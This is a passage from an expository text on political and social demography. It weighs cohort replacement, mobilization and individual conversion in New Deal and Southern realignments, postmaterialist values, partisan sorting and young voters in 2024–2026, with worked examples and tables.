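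Pew can't yet say whether this group will keep its habits, because most of its members were children when the pause began. They will be 23 to 27 in 2031, and most will probably have left home. Their attendance should still be clearly above the 26 to 29 percent found among people born in the 1980s and 1990s if it is to count as a new cohort pattern. If it has fallen into that range, their earlier lead was probably due to their age.

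Researchers will need a larger sample to tell. With another sample of 443 people, attendance would have to change by about eight percentage points before they could distinguish the change from sampling error. A sample of about 1,800 from the same birth years would have a margin of error of under three points, provided Pew asked the questions the same way.

Later surveys should also compare this group with other cohorts. If older adults become more religious by the same amount, a period effect is the better explanation. If people born from 2009 to 2013 start adulthood with high attendance and keep it after leaving home, the case for a generational change will be much stronger. The same pattern should also appear in other random-sample surveys, but it had not appeared in PRRI's by 2025. PRRI found that about 20 percent of young adults attended weekly in both 2024 and 2025, though this figure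 covers everyone aged 18 to 29 and would dilute a change among the very youngest.

Even a lasting change would take decades to affect the national figures much. People born from 2004 to 2008 will make up about 8 percent of adults. If their monthly attendance stayed 14 points above that of the group before them, national monthly attendance would rise by only a little over one point.

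## Party realignment in the New Deal and the white South

An electorate can change without generational replacement or anyone switching parties if adults who have never voted start voting. Suppose 500 of a county's 1,000 adults vote, 300 for the Republicans and 200 for the Democrats. At the next election, they all vote the same way again, and another 200 adults vote for the first time, 150 for the Democrats and 50 for the Republicans. The Democratic share rises from 40 to 50 percent. Political scientists call this mobilization, and they call an adult's switch from one party to another partisan conversion. Migration can also shift a state's vote without anyone changing party, for example if enough Republicans retire to a Democratic state.

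Mobilization can work much faster than cohort replacement. At about 1.7 percent a year, cohort replacement turns over less than 7 percent of the adult population between one presidential election and the next. Yet James Campbell (1985), in *Sources of the New Deal Realignment*, estimates that 27 percent of 1928 voters were new voters. Only about 3.5 million of these 9.8 million new voters were aged 21 to 24, and the rest were older.

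Much of the dispute about the 1930s stems from choices such as whether to study all adults or only voters. Someone who first votes at 40, for example, is new to the electorate but belongs to an older birth cohort. In a survey of all adults' party identification, her new loyalty appears as change within her cohort, but in a study of voters she is a newcomer.

### Remembered parties and polls from the time

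From 1904 to 1924, Democratic presidential candidates won an average of 37.5 percent of the vote. In 1936, during the Great Depression, Franklin Roosevelt won 60.8 percent after a first term spent on the New Deal, his programme of economic relief and reform. The Democrats were then the larger party for decades. Political scientists call such a lasting shift in party loyalties a realignment.

Kristi Andersen argued in 1979 that the Democrats had gained mainly by mobilizing new voters, who she said accounted for over 60 percent of the change. Her main evidence came from surveys between 1952 and 1972 that asked people which party they had identified with in the past. The answers are hard to believe, because they make the Democrats the largest party as early as 1920 and give them a lead of nearly two to one among young voters in 1924, when the Democratic candidate won 28.8 percent of the vote.

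Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, checked people's memories of their earlier party against panel surveys that had recorded it at the time. More than half of the people in a panel from 1972 to 1976 misreported their earlier party. Similarly, when asked how they voted in the past, many people name the party they prefer now, according to Schoen (2011).

Errors of this kind make conversion look less common than it was. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters in 1924 were Republicans and 40 were Democrats, and that 20 of the Republicans later converted. If half of the converts tell an interviewer in 1960 that they were always Democrats, the Democratic share in 1924 will appear to have been 50 percent, and conversion will seem to have added 10 points instead of 20.

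Erikson and Tedin (1981), in *The 1928–1936 Partisan Realignment*, used straw polls by the magazine *Literary Digest* and early Gallup polls, all taken at the time. They found that new voters were 15 points more Democratic than established voters in 1928, but only 3 points more in 1932 and 1 point less in 1936. By their calculation, new voters contributed 4.9 points, or 18 percent, of the 27.7-point Democratic gain between 1924 and 1936, which leaves 82 percent for conversion.

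The old polls had faults too. The *Literary Digest* reached too few new voters, and its 1928 figures imply that the Democrat Al Smith won about 36 percent of the vote, when he won 41 percent. But a five-point error is much less serious than reporting a two-to-one Democratic lead that probably never existed.

### How to credit a new voter

Campbell reworked the polls that Erikson and Tedin had used and reached the opposite conclusion, attributing 64 percent of the realignment to mobilization and 36 percent to conversion. He objected first to their definition of a new voter. *Voter Mobilization and the New Deal Realignment* (1986) gives the example of an imaginary Irish immigrant, Patrick Murphy, who settled in the United States in 1910 and first voted in 1928, for Smith, a fellow Catholic. Erikson and Tedin would count Murphy as a new voter in 1928 but as an established one in 1932 and 1936.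 Campbell counts him as new in all three elections because he had no voting record before the realignment and so could not have converted.

Campbell estimates that nearly 40 percent of the people Erikson and Tedin treated as established voters in 1936 had first voted in 1928 or 1932. The table shows his figures for 1936.

| | Voted before 1928 | First voted in 1928–36 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters, % | 50 | 50 |
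| Voted Democratic, % | 56.4 | 65.1 |
| Difference from the old average of 37.5%, in points | +18.9 | +27.6 |
| Contribution to the Democratic gain, in points | 9.5 | 13.8 |

New voters account for 59 percent of the gain in this table. Campbell got 64 percent by averaging the elections of 1928, 1932 and 1936, because 1936 was an unusually good year for the Democrats.

Campbell's other objection, to the baseline, matters far more. He measured new voters against the old Democratic average, whereas Erikson and Tedin measured them against established voters in the same election. On Campbell's figures, the Democrats would have won 56.4 percent in 1936 without the new voters, 4.4 points less than they did. That difference is 19 percent of the gain, almost the same as Erikson and Tedin's 18 percent, even though Patrick Murphy is now in the right group. The three-election averages give 28 percent.

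Campbell's baseline shows which people supplied the additional Democratic share, while Erikson and Tedin's shows how much the newcomers added to a shift that was happening anyway. If new voters had voted exactly like the rest of the electorate, they would have accounted for half of the gain under Campbell's method, because they were half of the electorate, and for none of it under Erikson and Tedin's. This is also why Campbell's estimate moved only from 58 to 67 percent when he varied his assumptions.

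Campbell should have been more doubtful of one of those assumptions, that the 15-point gap in 1928 between first-time and older voters never closed. He relied on it because the polls for 1932 and 1936 did not separate the two groups. He tried gaps of 12 and 18 points but not a much smaller one, even though Smith's Catholic supporters may well have been a special case.

The dispute hardly matters for the election result. The Democrats would have won a majority in 1936 without the new voters, and Campbell estimates that they would have won 55.2 percent without the converts.

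### Converts who went back

A vote for Roosevelt in 1936 did not necessarily make someone a Democrat for life. In *The New Deal Realignment in Real Time*, Norpoth, Sidman and Suong followed party identification through nearly 200 polls from 1937 to 1952, with close to half a million respondents in all. In the first poll, in March 1937, 52 percent called themselves Democrats and 31 percent Republicans. That lead soon shrank, and by 1940 the parties were almost level. The Democrats established a lasting lead only in 1948, although Erikson and Tedin had taken the 1937 lead as a sign that the realignment was essentially complete.

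Election results also suggest that much of the early gain was temporary. Caughey et al. (2020) describe a steady Republican comeback in Congress that began in 1938 and produced a brief majority in 1946.

When Norpoth and colleagues divided people by decade of birth, they found that many older converts had returned to the Republicans. By 1952 Republicans had a very large lead among people born in the 1870s, and the parties were nearly even among those born from the 1880s to the 1900s. Democrats kept a solid lead among people born in the 1910s, who came of age during the Depression, and had an even larger one among those born in the 1920s, who came of age during the Second World War and the prosperity that followed. This last group was the largest ten-year cohort by 1952.

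The polls used quotas that let interviewers choose whom to approach, and they included too few Southerners and Black Americans. These biases were fairly constant, so they should distort the estimated level of Democratic support more than its trend. A more serious problem is that the cohort figures leave out Independents. An older cohort could look more Republican because some of its Democrats had become Independents, even if no one had returned to the Republican Party.

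Americans born between 1896 and 1907 mostly came of age under Republican dominance, yet over the whole period more of them were Democrats than Republicans. Some must have become Democrats as adults and stayed Democrats, though the polls don't show whether they had been Republicans or, like Patrick Murphy, had never had a party.

Both old and new voters moved towards Roosevelt, so the landslides of the 1930s did not depend on either group alone. The lasting Democratic lead came more from younger cohorts. This partly supports Andersen, although much of the lead came from ordinary cohort replacement in the 1940s rather than from older non-voters who started to vote in 1928 or 1932.

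### The white South between 1952 and the 1980s

The same question applies in reverse to the white South, where the Democrats lost their majority. *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?* (Kuziemko and Washington 2018) reports that in the mid-twentieth century, whites in the 11 states of the former Confederacy were 25 percentage points more likely than other whites to call themselves Democrats. That gap later disappeared and then reversed.

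In *Partisan Dealignment in the Postwar South*, Beck (1977) used the national election surveys from 1952 to 1972 to separate four sources of change, estimating what Southerners' party loyalties in 1972 would have been under other conditions. To measure the effect of migration, he removed people who had moved into the region and put back those who had left. To measure the effect of mobilizing Black Southerners, whom many states had kept from voting, he moved 30.4 percent of them back into the category of people with no attachment to a major party, because that was the share of Black Southerners in the category in 1952. Migration had weakened the Democrats, but Black mobilization had almost made up for it.

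Beck concluded that change came mainly from cohort replacement among whites who had grown up in the South. Those who reached adulthood after the Second World War increasingly called themselves Independents but were not yet becoming Republicans. He therefore called the change a dealignment, a loss of loyalty to one party without a matching gain for the other.

Bruce Campbell (not James Campbell) also published on white Southerners in 1977 and gave more weight to conversion. Later reviews disagree about how much more. Shaffer (2008), in *The Transformation of Partisan Politics in the American South*, says Bruce Campbell attributed the change to conversion rather than to replacement or migration. Prysby, in *The Newest Southerners*, says Campbell found both replacement and conversion important.

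Prysby also summarises two studies from the 1980s. John Petrocik (1987) attributed much of the Democratic decline and Republican growth to older cohorts changing their loyalties. Harold Stanley (1988) found shifts of similar size among older and younger white Southerners, but thought the younger generation had contributed more to the total shift because it was growing.

### Different answers from overlapping data

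Beck and Stanley were partly describing different years. Beck's data stop in 1972, while Stanley's run to the mid-1980s. If many older Democrats left the party only after 1972, both could be right about the years they studied.

Beck and Petrocik also measured different things. Beck counted people who leaned towards a party as Independents, so an older man who moved from "Democrat" to "Independent, but closer to the Republicans" looked like a case of dealignment. Petrocik was explaining Republican growth, which had barely begun in Beck's data. Small samples made it harder to see changes within cohorts. Beck found such large sampling errors in his full cohort table that he combined native whites into two broad generations for much of his analysis.

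Stanley's result also points back to the New Deal baseline problem. For example, Democratic identification in a region could fall by 20 points in both generations while the younger generation grows.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in the older generation, % | 75 | 55 |
| Democrats in the younger generation, % | 60 | 40 |
| Younger generation's share of adults, % | 20 | 60 |
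| Democrats among all adults, % | 72 | 46 |

By Kitagawa's method, 20 of the 26 points come from change within the generations and six from the growth of the younger one, so conversion seems to explain 77 percent of the decline. But if we measure each generation's distance from the original 72 percent, as James Campbell did for the New Deal, the younger one accounts for 19.2 of the 26 points, or 74 percent. It can be true both that most of the change happened within generations and that most of it came from the young. The younger generation's large share isn't evidence of cohort replacement, because that generation includes many people who had been Democrats and left the party.

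### Party loyalty as a social identity

To become Republicans, most white Southerners who lived through these decades would have had to change an identity that people usually keep. Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler argued in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002) that party identification works much like a religious or ethnic identity. People choose the party whose supporters seem most like themselves, and then rarely switch. In this account, the South was the great exception because the Republican Party's image changed, and being a Republican became respectable as white Southerners took leading positions in the party during the 1980s and 1990s.

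Green and colleagues thought that Republican identification had grown among white Southerners of every ideology, and that conservatism and Republicanism had become more closely linked because older conservative Democrats had died. In *Exploring the Bases of Partisanship in the American Electorate*, Abramowitz and Saunders (2005) dispute much of this account. They found that since the 1970s the Republicans' net advantage had risen by 54 points among conservative white Southerners and fallen by 7 points among liberal ones. Some people may have started calling themselves conservative after they became Republicans, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

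Green and colleagues thought that conversion in the South had nearly stopped. Abramowitz and Saunders answered with exit polls, in which the Republican lead in party identification among white Southerners grew from 17 points in 2000 to 31 points in 2004. Replacement would have added less than 14 points in those four years, even if everyone who died had been a Democrat and every newcomer a Republican. But exit polls interview only people who voted, so higher turnout among Republicans could explain some of the rise.

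*The End of the Solidly Democratic South*, by Osborne, Sears and Valentino, offers a better test because it uses a longer series of surveys. It compares white Southerners born before 1936 with younger ones in the American National Election Studies from 1960 to 2008. If party loyalties become fixed during people's impressionable years, the older group should have stayed Democratic while younger cohorts started out less Democratic. The older group did stay Democratic for longer, but all the cohorts changed at comparable rates, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

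Osborne and colleagues conclude that cohort replacement and change within cohorts both drove the realignment. They think party loyalties are usually stable and that only very large events, such as the struggle over civil rights, interrupt that stability.

### Civil rights and the spring of 1963

Kuziemko and Washington tested whether civil rights drove white Southerners from the Democratic Party. From 1958, Gallup repeatedly asked people whether they would vote for a well-qualified Black candidate for president if their own party nominated one. Kuziemko and Washington use the term "racially conservative" for those who said no. In 1958, about 90 percent of white Southerners and just over 60 percent of other whites fit this description.

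The study divides the years from 1958 to 1980 at the spring of 1963, when events led President Kennedy, a Democrat, to propose a ban on segregation in businesses open to the public. Before then, many voters saw little difference between the parties on race. In 1960, only 10 percent of white Southerners thought the Democrats were more likely than the Republicans to push for school integration. By 1964, 45 percent did, although the question was worded differently.

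They first measured how much further Democratic identification fell among white Southerners than among other whites. They then added racial views to the model to see how much of that difference came from racially conservative Southerners. The table gives the results in percentage points, from models that allow for fixed differences between states.

| | Gallup only | Gallup and General Social Survey |
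|---|---|---|
| White Southerners, relative to other whites | −14.3 | −14.8 |
| White Southerners who were not racially conservative | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| Additional change among the racially conservative | −19.7 | −18.6 |

Once the model includes racial views, no decline remains among other white Southerners, so Kuziemko and Washington conclude that racially conservative whites explain the entire loss. Their text puts the relative loss at 17 points, slightly more than these models do. The estimates are less exact than the word "entire" implies, because the +3.4 estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, partly because so few white Southerners accepted a Black president before 1963.

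Kuziemko and Washington found little support for the main rival explanation, that Southerners turned against a party that favoured redistribution as economic growth made them richer. Even on the most generous estimate of income's effect, household incomes would have had to rise by 600 percent in two years to match the effect of civil rights. Negative views of women, Catholics or Jews also did not predict who left the party in 1963.

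Kuziemko and Washington describe the Democrats' loss as defection, but their surveys drew a new sample each time and did not follow individuals. A racially conservative man who turned 21 in 1970 and identified as an Independent contributes to the decline, though he never left the Democrats. Changing racial views can also lower the Democratic share of racially conservative people. Suppose 60 of 90 such people are Democrats, and 20 of those Democrats come to accept a Black president, so they no longer count as racially conservative. The Democratic share of the group falls from 67 to 57 percent, although nobody has left the party.

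The size of the loss doesn't rule out replacement either. For replacement alone to produce a relative fall of 14 points over 22 years, new white Southern adults would have to be about 38 points less Democratic than those who died, beyond any such gap in the rest of the country. That difference is large but not impossible.

Timing is better evidence that individuals changed. Gallup asked about Kennedy's performance roughly once a month, and his approval among white Southerners fell relative to other whites when more newspaper articles linked him with civil rights. The pattern held when Kuziemko and Washington controlled for coverage of other subjects, such as Cuba and the Soviet Union. Cohort replacement can't produce swings within months. But people withdraw approval of a president more easily than loyalty to a party, so these swings show that adults reacted quickly, not that they immediately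 stopped being Democrats.

Many white Southerners had already left the Democratic Party before Kennedy, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, after President Truman took the party's first steps towards supporting civil rights in 1948. Kuziemko and Washington also link these losses to racial views, but they have much less data for those years and treat the result with more caution.

### Votes first, party labels later

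White Southerners seem to have stopped voting for Democratic presidents long before they stopped calling themselves Democrats. In the ten states Beck studied, the Democratic share of the two-party presidential vote fell from 66 percent in 1948 to 48 percent in 1956. It stayed near half until 1968 and dropped to 29 percent in 1972. These figures include Black voters, who overwhelmingly supported the Democrats from 1964, so the fall among whites must have been larger.

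Southern loyalty to the Democrats lasted much longer in state legislative elections and party identification than in presidential voting. In 1975, Democrats still held 88 percent of the lower-house seats and 92 percent of the upper-house seats in these states' legislatures. Shaffer cites research that the Democrats lost their lead in party identification among all Southerners in 1984, and that most white Southerners identified as Republicans by the mid-1990s. By this dating, party identification shifted at least a decade after the presidential vote, and nearly three decades after it if we count from 1956.

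Part of the explanation is that Southern Democrats could vote differently in different elections. A conservative Mississippian could reject George McGovern, the liberal Democratic candidate for president in 1972, and still support John Stennis, the state's popular Democratic senator. Only about half of native white voters from the older generation who still called themselves Democrats voted for the party's presidential candidate in 1968, and about a quarter did in 1972.

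The delay between voting for another party and identifying with it helps explain why Beck and Petrocik disagreed. A white Southerner born in 1920 might vote Republican for president from 1964 but not call himself an Independent until 1978 or a Republican until 1986. A study of party identification that ends in 1972 would count him as a stable Democrat, and so give more weight to replacement, while one that continues into the late 1980s would count him as a convert. In his work on the New Deal, James Campbell warned that party identification can understate conversion, because people may change how they vote long before they admit to leaving a party they have identified with for years.

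The order of events in the region is well established, but that the same people went through all the stages is an inference. People who vote for the other party don't always change their party identity. Beck points out that Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, won two presidential elections while most Americans remained loyal to the Democrats. The voters of 1972 and the new Republicans of the 1980s could also have been largely different people.

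Osborne and colleagues' cohort comparisons make it very likely that many white Southerners left the Democrats as adults. How many did so soon after 1963 is less certain, because the evidence combines a change in party identification over many years with a rapid change in presidential approval. Younger cohorts clearly extended the realignment. Prysby reports that Richard Nadeau and Harold Stanley found native white Southerners born after 1963 to be more Republican than earlier generations, although the older generations had also become more Republican since the mid-1980s. None of these studies reliably estimates how much of the whole change came from cohort replacement.

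To confirm the sequence in individuals, we would need a panel that followed white Southerners from the 1950s to the 1990s. The closest evidence here is a national panel of students who finished high school in 1965. According to Norpoth and colleagues, the class was heavily Democratic in 1965, then became largely Independent, and had moved to the Republicans in large numbers by the Reagan years. Its members were then in their thirties, well past the age when party loyalties are supposed to settle.

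## Political change since the 1970s: values, party sorting and young voters

Party realignment in the white South followed an open conflict over civil rights. Politics can also change with less open conflict if each generation grows up with different priorities from its parents. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys from six countries to argue that prosperity was causing this kind of generational change.

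Inglehart's theory holds that people give most weight to whatever is scarce and largely keep the priorities they formed before adulthood. Someone who grew up poor in the 1930s would therefore keep putting economic security first even after becoming well off, while someone who grew up in the prosperous 1960s would take security for granted and care more about self-expression. Inglehart called the first set of priorities materialist and the second postmaterialist, and he expected postmaterialist priorities to spread as younger cohorts replaced older ones.

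### Postmaterialist values in Western Europe

In the usual survey question, people choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. People who choose order and prices count as materialists, and those who choose a say in government and free speech count as postmaterialists. Everyone else is mixed. A country's score is its percentage of postmaterialists minus its percentage of materialists, so a country with 20 percent postmaterialists and 35 percent materialists scores −15.

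Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, estimated how much of the change in these scores between the early 1970s and 1990 came from cohort replacement. They imagined a population with no deaths and no new arrivals, gave each original cohort its actual score in later surveys, and compared the result with the real population. Replacement was the main source of the growth of postmaterialism in France, Italy and Ireland, and contributed to it in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In Belgium, where values hardly changed, replacement may have prevented a move towards materialism.

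Abramson and Inglehart's earlier forecast of how fast postmaterialism would grow was too low. All six cohorts they could follow from 1985 to 1990 became more postmaterialist, which replacement alone would not produce. They said they could forecast replacement but not period effects. They also expected replacement to slow over the next two decades, because low birth rates since the late 1970s meant fewer people would reach adulthood.

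Adults tended to give more materialist answers when inflation was higher. Across the survey years, the correlation between inflation and materialism was between 0.63 and 0.87 in seven of the eight countries, and 0.33 in Belgium. The table shows how far the cohorts moved together, using scores from *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (Tormos 2012), which combined six of the countries and extended the series to 1999.

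| Born | 1970 | 1981 | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916–25 | −31 | −46 | −21 | −38 |
| 1926–35 | −28 | −42 | −14 | −31 |
| 1936–45 | −19 | −35 | −7 | −13 |
| 1946–54 | +4 | −27 | +3 | −12 |
| 1955–64 | | −19 | +8 | −8 |
| 1965–74 | | | +11 | −5 |

Between 1981 and 1989, scores rose by 25 to 30 points in every cohort the table covers for both years. Cohort replacement could have raised the population's score by only about seven points in that time, even if new adults had scored 50 points higher than the people who died. Yet the cohorts stayed in almost the same order throughout, with younger ones nearly always more postmaterialist.

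Tormos objects that Inglehart treated period effects as short-lived fluctuations. He argues that if economic security rises for decades, adults of all ages should become steadily more postmaterialist. Tormos concludes that 63 to 76 percent of the growth in postmaterialism from 1970 to 1999 happened within cohorts.

That estimate looks too high. It comes from straight lines that Tormos fitted to the scores with and without replacement. The line for the real population rises by 26.8 points, but the actual score rose by 15.3. The gap arises because the line turns a slump around 1980 and a peak around 1989 into a steady climb. The higher estimates in his range also leave out the oldest cohorts once few of their members remain. Removing a very materialist group raises the average even if nobody changes their mind, so these estimates count some replacement as change within cohorts.

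The population's score rose by about 18 points between the average of Tormos's first three surveys and the average of his last three, while the four cohorts present throughout rose by only three or four points on average. Adults changed their answers a great deal from year to year, but most of the lasting growth came from cohort replacement. This supports Inglehart's long-term prediction better than Tormos's conclusion suggests. Inglehart also concluded, after reviewing more than 35 years of evidence, that the change was between generations.

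The question may not measure values very well, though. A woman whose values stayed the same might choose fighting rising prices in 1981 because prices were rising quickly, and free speech in 1989 because they no longer were. In the Spanish version of his article, *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto*, Tormos acknowledges that critics such as Clarke and Dutt doubt that the index measures a basic value. The swings in the table are therefore weak evidence that adults' values changed, but the gaps between cohorts are harder to explain by inflation, since everyone in a survey faces the same inflation.

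### Ideological sorting in the United States

An electorate becomes sorted when conservatives gather in one party and liberals in the other. In 1972, according to Abramowitz and Saunders, 42 percent of white Americans who identified with a party were liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans, and 20 percent were conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans. By 2004 the figures were 59 and 9 percent. The parties had also become easier to tell apart. The share of Americans who could place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale and placed the Democrats to the left of the Republicans rose from 48 to 67 percent.

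Green, Palmquist and Schickler thought the white South was the main exception to stable party loyalties. Abramowitz and Saunders agree that most people keep their party, but they also found a shift among white Americans outside the South, from a 13-point Democratic lead in party identification in the 1960s to a five-point Republican lead by 2002–04.

Replacement could have produced a shift of that size over nearly forty years. It is much less likely to have produced the fastest part of the shift, from a nine-point Democratic lead in the 1970s to a two-point deficit in the 1980s. Only about 17 percent of adults are new after ten years, so for replacement alone to cause this change, the Republican lead had to be about 65 points larger among new adults than among those who died. Some adults outside the South must have changed party, although the Democrats regained a small lead there in the 1990s.

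Sorting also happened within cohorts. Among white Southerners who were in their twenties in the 1970s, the correlation between ideology and party rose from 0.27 to 0.54 by the 1990s. Among white Northerners in the same cohort, it rose from 0.34 to 0.61. People may connect their views to a party more closely as they grow older, but the correlation also rose in nearly all the older cohorts, so ageing probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

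A conservative Democrat can become sorted by joining the Republicans or by becoming more liberal. Abramowitz and Saunders argue that people mostly changed party. Between 1972 and 2004, the share of conservatives who called themselves Republicans rose from 39 to 80 percent among white Southerners and from 48 to 82 percent among white Catholics. If new Republicans were adopting their party's views, average conservatism in both groups should have risen, but it stayed about the same.

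An unchanged average doesn't rule out changes in individuals' views. Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans all start at 4 on a seven-point scale of conservatism. If the Democrats move to 3.5 and the Republicans to 4.5, the average is still 4, but the parties are better sorted even though nobody has changed party. Such shifts couldn't explain why the Republicans grew in both groups, but they could explain part of the sorting.

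A panel is a better test because it records each person's party and views before either changes. Abramowitz and Saunders used an election panel of 597 people interviewed in both 1992 and 1996. They measured ideology with 11 questions, on subjects such as abortion and health insurance, so a single careless answer mattered less. Among white respondents with the same party identification in 1992, the more conservative ones had become more Republican by 1996 and the more liberal ones more Democratic. But Republicans did not become significantly more conservative than their 1992 views would predict, nor did Democrats become significantly more liberal.

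The result favours the explanation that people changed party to fit their views. This agrees with the General Social Survey panels, in which adults over 30 changed party more readily than ideology, though later work found about as much lasting change in both. With fewer than 600 people, the election panel could easily have missed a modest effect of party on ideology. It also covers only four years, well after sorting began, so we can't use it to estimate how many people moved in each direction over the whole period.

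### Weighting events by the age of the voter

In his 2008 essay, Andrew Gelman proposed comparing age graphs from different years but put off a full study of age and voting, joking that young people might be voting Republican again by the time he did it. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach eventually carried out the study in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (2021).

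White voters' support for Republican presidential candidates peaked and dipped at different ages in each of the five elections from 2000 to 2016. When the same votes are plotted by year of birth, the curves for the five elections nearly coincide, with support peaking among people born around 1941 and 1968 and dipping among those born around 1952. This suggests that the peaks and dips reflect cohort rather than age, and the evidence is fairly safe from the identification problem because it depends on bends in the curves.

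Their model explains these bends by the events people lived through. It uses presidential approval ratings as a summary of those events. For each year, $x$ is the president's approval rating minus 50, with the sign reversed for a Democrat. When Eisenhower, a Republican, averaged 71 percent in 1960, $x$ was +21. When Kennedy, a Democrat, averaged 88 percent in 1961, it was −38. A positive number favours the Republicans. The generational part of a voter's preference at age $a$ adds up these numbers since birth:

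$$\gamma = \Omega_g \sum_{i=1}^{a} w_i\, x_{c+i}$$

Here $c$ is the year of birth, $w_i$ is the weight of events at age $i$, and $\Omega_g$ lets the effect differ between non-Southern whites, Southern whites and minorities. The model also includes separate effects for age, sex and the election.

Ghitza and colleagues used 215,693 survey responses from between 1960 and 2016 to estimate how much political events at each age influence a generation's party preference. Events in early childhood hardly mattered. Events had the most influence between the ages of about 14 and 24, and those at 18 had nearly three times as much as those later in life. By 40 a generation's preferred party was almost fixed, though later events still had some effect.

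Later events can outweigh an early impression. Suppose each year's events have a weight of 3 when a woman is 18 to 21 and 2 when she is in her thirties. Four years of an unpopular Republican president from age 18 to 21, with $x$ at −10, give her a total of −120. Eight years of a popular Republican in her thirties, with $x$ at +10, add 160 and leave her at +40, leaning slightly Republican.

Something similar happened to people born around 1952. In the 1972 election, 53 percent of white voters under 25 supported Nixon, compared with 70 percent of older white voters, the largest such gap in the data. In *The Widening Gap*, Kohut (2008) says young voters supported the Democrats much more strongly than their elders did from 1968 to 1980, but that the baby boomers' views were much less distinctive by 1984. In the model, about 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events after 1968 neutralised the generation's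 early Democratic leaning, but white voters born in 1952 remained 5 to 10 points more Democratic than those born in 1968.

A model with only election and group effects explained 29 percent of the variation among non-Southern whites, and adding age-weighted events raised this to 59 percent. The increase was smaller among Southern whites, from 26 to 38 percent, and among minorities, from 32 to 43 percent. The generational effect was less than half as strong for minorities as for whites. Ghitza and colleagues suggest that immigrants may not have experienced American events during their formative years, and that Black voters' consistent support for the Democrats leaves little generational change to detect.

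The model gets around the identification problem by assuming that lasting cohort differences come from events that approval ratings capture. If a generation grew more liberal because more of its members went to college, for example, the model would miss the change or attribute it to whichever president was popular at the time. It also assumes that the age weights are the same for every generation. In *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election* (2020), Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman questioned whether generations are still comparable when politics is so polarized.

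### Switching and turnout in 2024 and 2026

Young Americans' votes have changed much faster in recent elections than the model, in which impressions accumulate slowly, would suggest. CIRCLE's *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026), from a research centre at Tufts University, reports that voters under 30 favoured Democratic House candidates by at least 25 points in each election from 2018 to 2022, but by only 14 points in 2024. In that year's presidential race, they backed the Democrat Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 11 points in one survey and 4 in another. In November 2026 they favoured House Democrats by 66 percent to 31.

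People who changed their minds account for only part of these shifts. According to Tufts Now's *Young Voters Shifted Toward Trump but Still Favored Harris Overall* (2024), fewer young people voted in 2024 than in 2020. The Democrats may therefore have lost ground partly because some of their supporters didn't vote. The best way to separate vote switching from changes in turnout is to survey the same people over time, record how they voted at each election, and check official records to confirm that they did vote.

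We can make a rough estimate for 2026. NHPR's *How Gen Z voters helped fuel a blue wave for Democrats* (2026) reports CIRCLE's early finding that 15 percent of young people who backed Trump in 2024 voted for a House Democrat in 2026. CIRCLE puts youth turnout at 47 percent in 2024 and, in an early estimate, 27 percent in 2026. Turnout usually drops in a midterm, but the result depends on whose supporters stay home. The table starts with 1,000 young people who voted in 2024, 510 for Harris and 470 for Trump. We assume that the 15 percent applies to the Trump voters who voted again in 2026.

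| | Equal turnout | Unequal turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters who vote again | 291 (57%) | 357 (70%) |
| Trump voters who vote again | 268 (57%) | 216 (46%) |
| Trump voters who switch to the Democrats | 40 | 32 |
| Democratic votes | 331 | 389 |
| Republican votes | 228 | 184 |
| Democratic lead, in points | 18 | 36 |

If Harris's and Trump's voters turned out again at equal rates, switching would raise the Democratic lead from 4 points to 18, less than half of the increase that CIRCLE's figures imply. For the lead to reach about 35 points, Harris's voters would have to turn out again at about one and a half times the rate of Trump's. That is plausible, since half of Democrats but a third of Republicans said they would definitely vote in an October Harvard poll of young people, also reported by NHPR.

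The calculation leaves out first-time voters and Harris voters who moved to the Republicans. It may also understate switching, because some people who turned against Trump may no longer say they voted for him. Other people fit neither explanation. The Los Angeles Times article *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year* (2026) describes a 24-year-old in North Carolina who has no party and had skipped every election until he voted for a Democrat in 2026. He is an example of mobilization, like many new voters of the 1930s.

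Surveys also differ on the size of the 2026 lead. Deckman (2026), in *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means*, cites exit polls that put it at 48 points, 13 more than CIRCLE's figure. She cautions that exit polls aren't final, and that a Pew study of validated voters, which checks turnout against official records, should give a better estimate in spring 2027. CIRCLE's early turnout estimates can also change substantially. Its first estimate for 2024 was 42 percent, five points below the later one.

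### Why one or two elections are not enough

A large Democratic lead among young voters in one election could be an age, period or cohort effect, or the result of who turned out. Young voters also strongly supported Democrats in 2025, when 70 percent voted for Abigail Spanberger for governor of Virginia and 75 percent for Zohran Mamdani for mayor of New York (Beihl 2026). But those elections were only a year earlier, so they do little to distinguish a generational change from a reaction to current events.

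"Voters under 30" are not a birth cohort either, because two of the group's 12 birth years are replaced between one national election and the next. Even if new voters had favoured the Democrats by 60 points and those who turned 30 by only 4, this turnover would have raised the Democrats' lead in the group by about nine points between 2024 and 2026. Most of the increase must have come from people who were under 30 at both elections, either because some switched parties or because different people voted.

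CIRCLE gives the Democrats the same 35-point lead among young voters in the 2018 midterms as in 2026, and Deckman's figures for the two years are almost identical, at 49 and 48 points. Eight of the 12 birth years in the age group had changed in between, so the similar results came from largely different people. Both elections were midterms during a Trump presidency, so a reaction to the president is at least as plausible an explanation as a feature of either generation.

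Young people can vote for Democrats without a lasting change in outlook. Recent polls cited by CIRCLE suggest that young people are split about evenly among liberals, moderates and conservatives, even though two-thirds of young voters chose Democrats in 2026. John Della Volpe, who runs the Harvard poll, told the Los Angeles Times that young voters are "up for grabs".

Some longer-lasting differences are better supported. Fisher (2025) finds that Americans born since 1973 have started their adult lives voting considerably more Democratic than older generations. The finding is based on many birth years and several elections, though early votes don't show whether people will keep voting that way.

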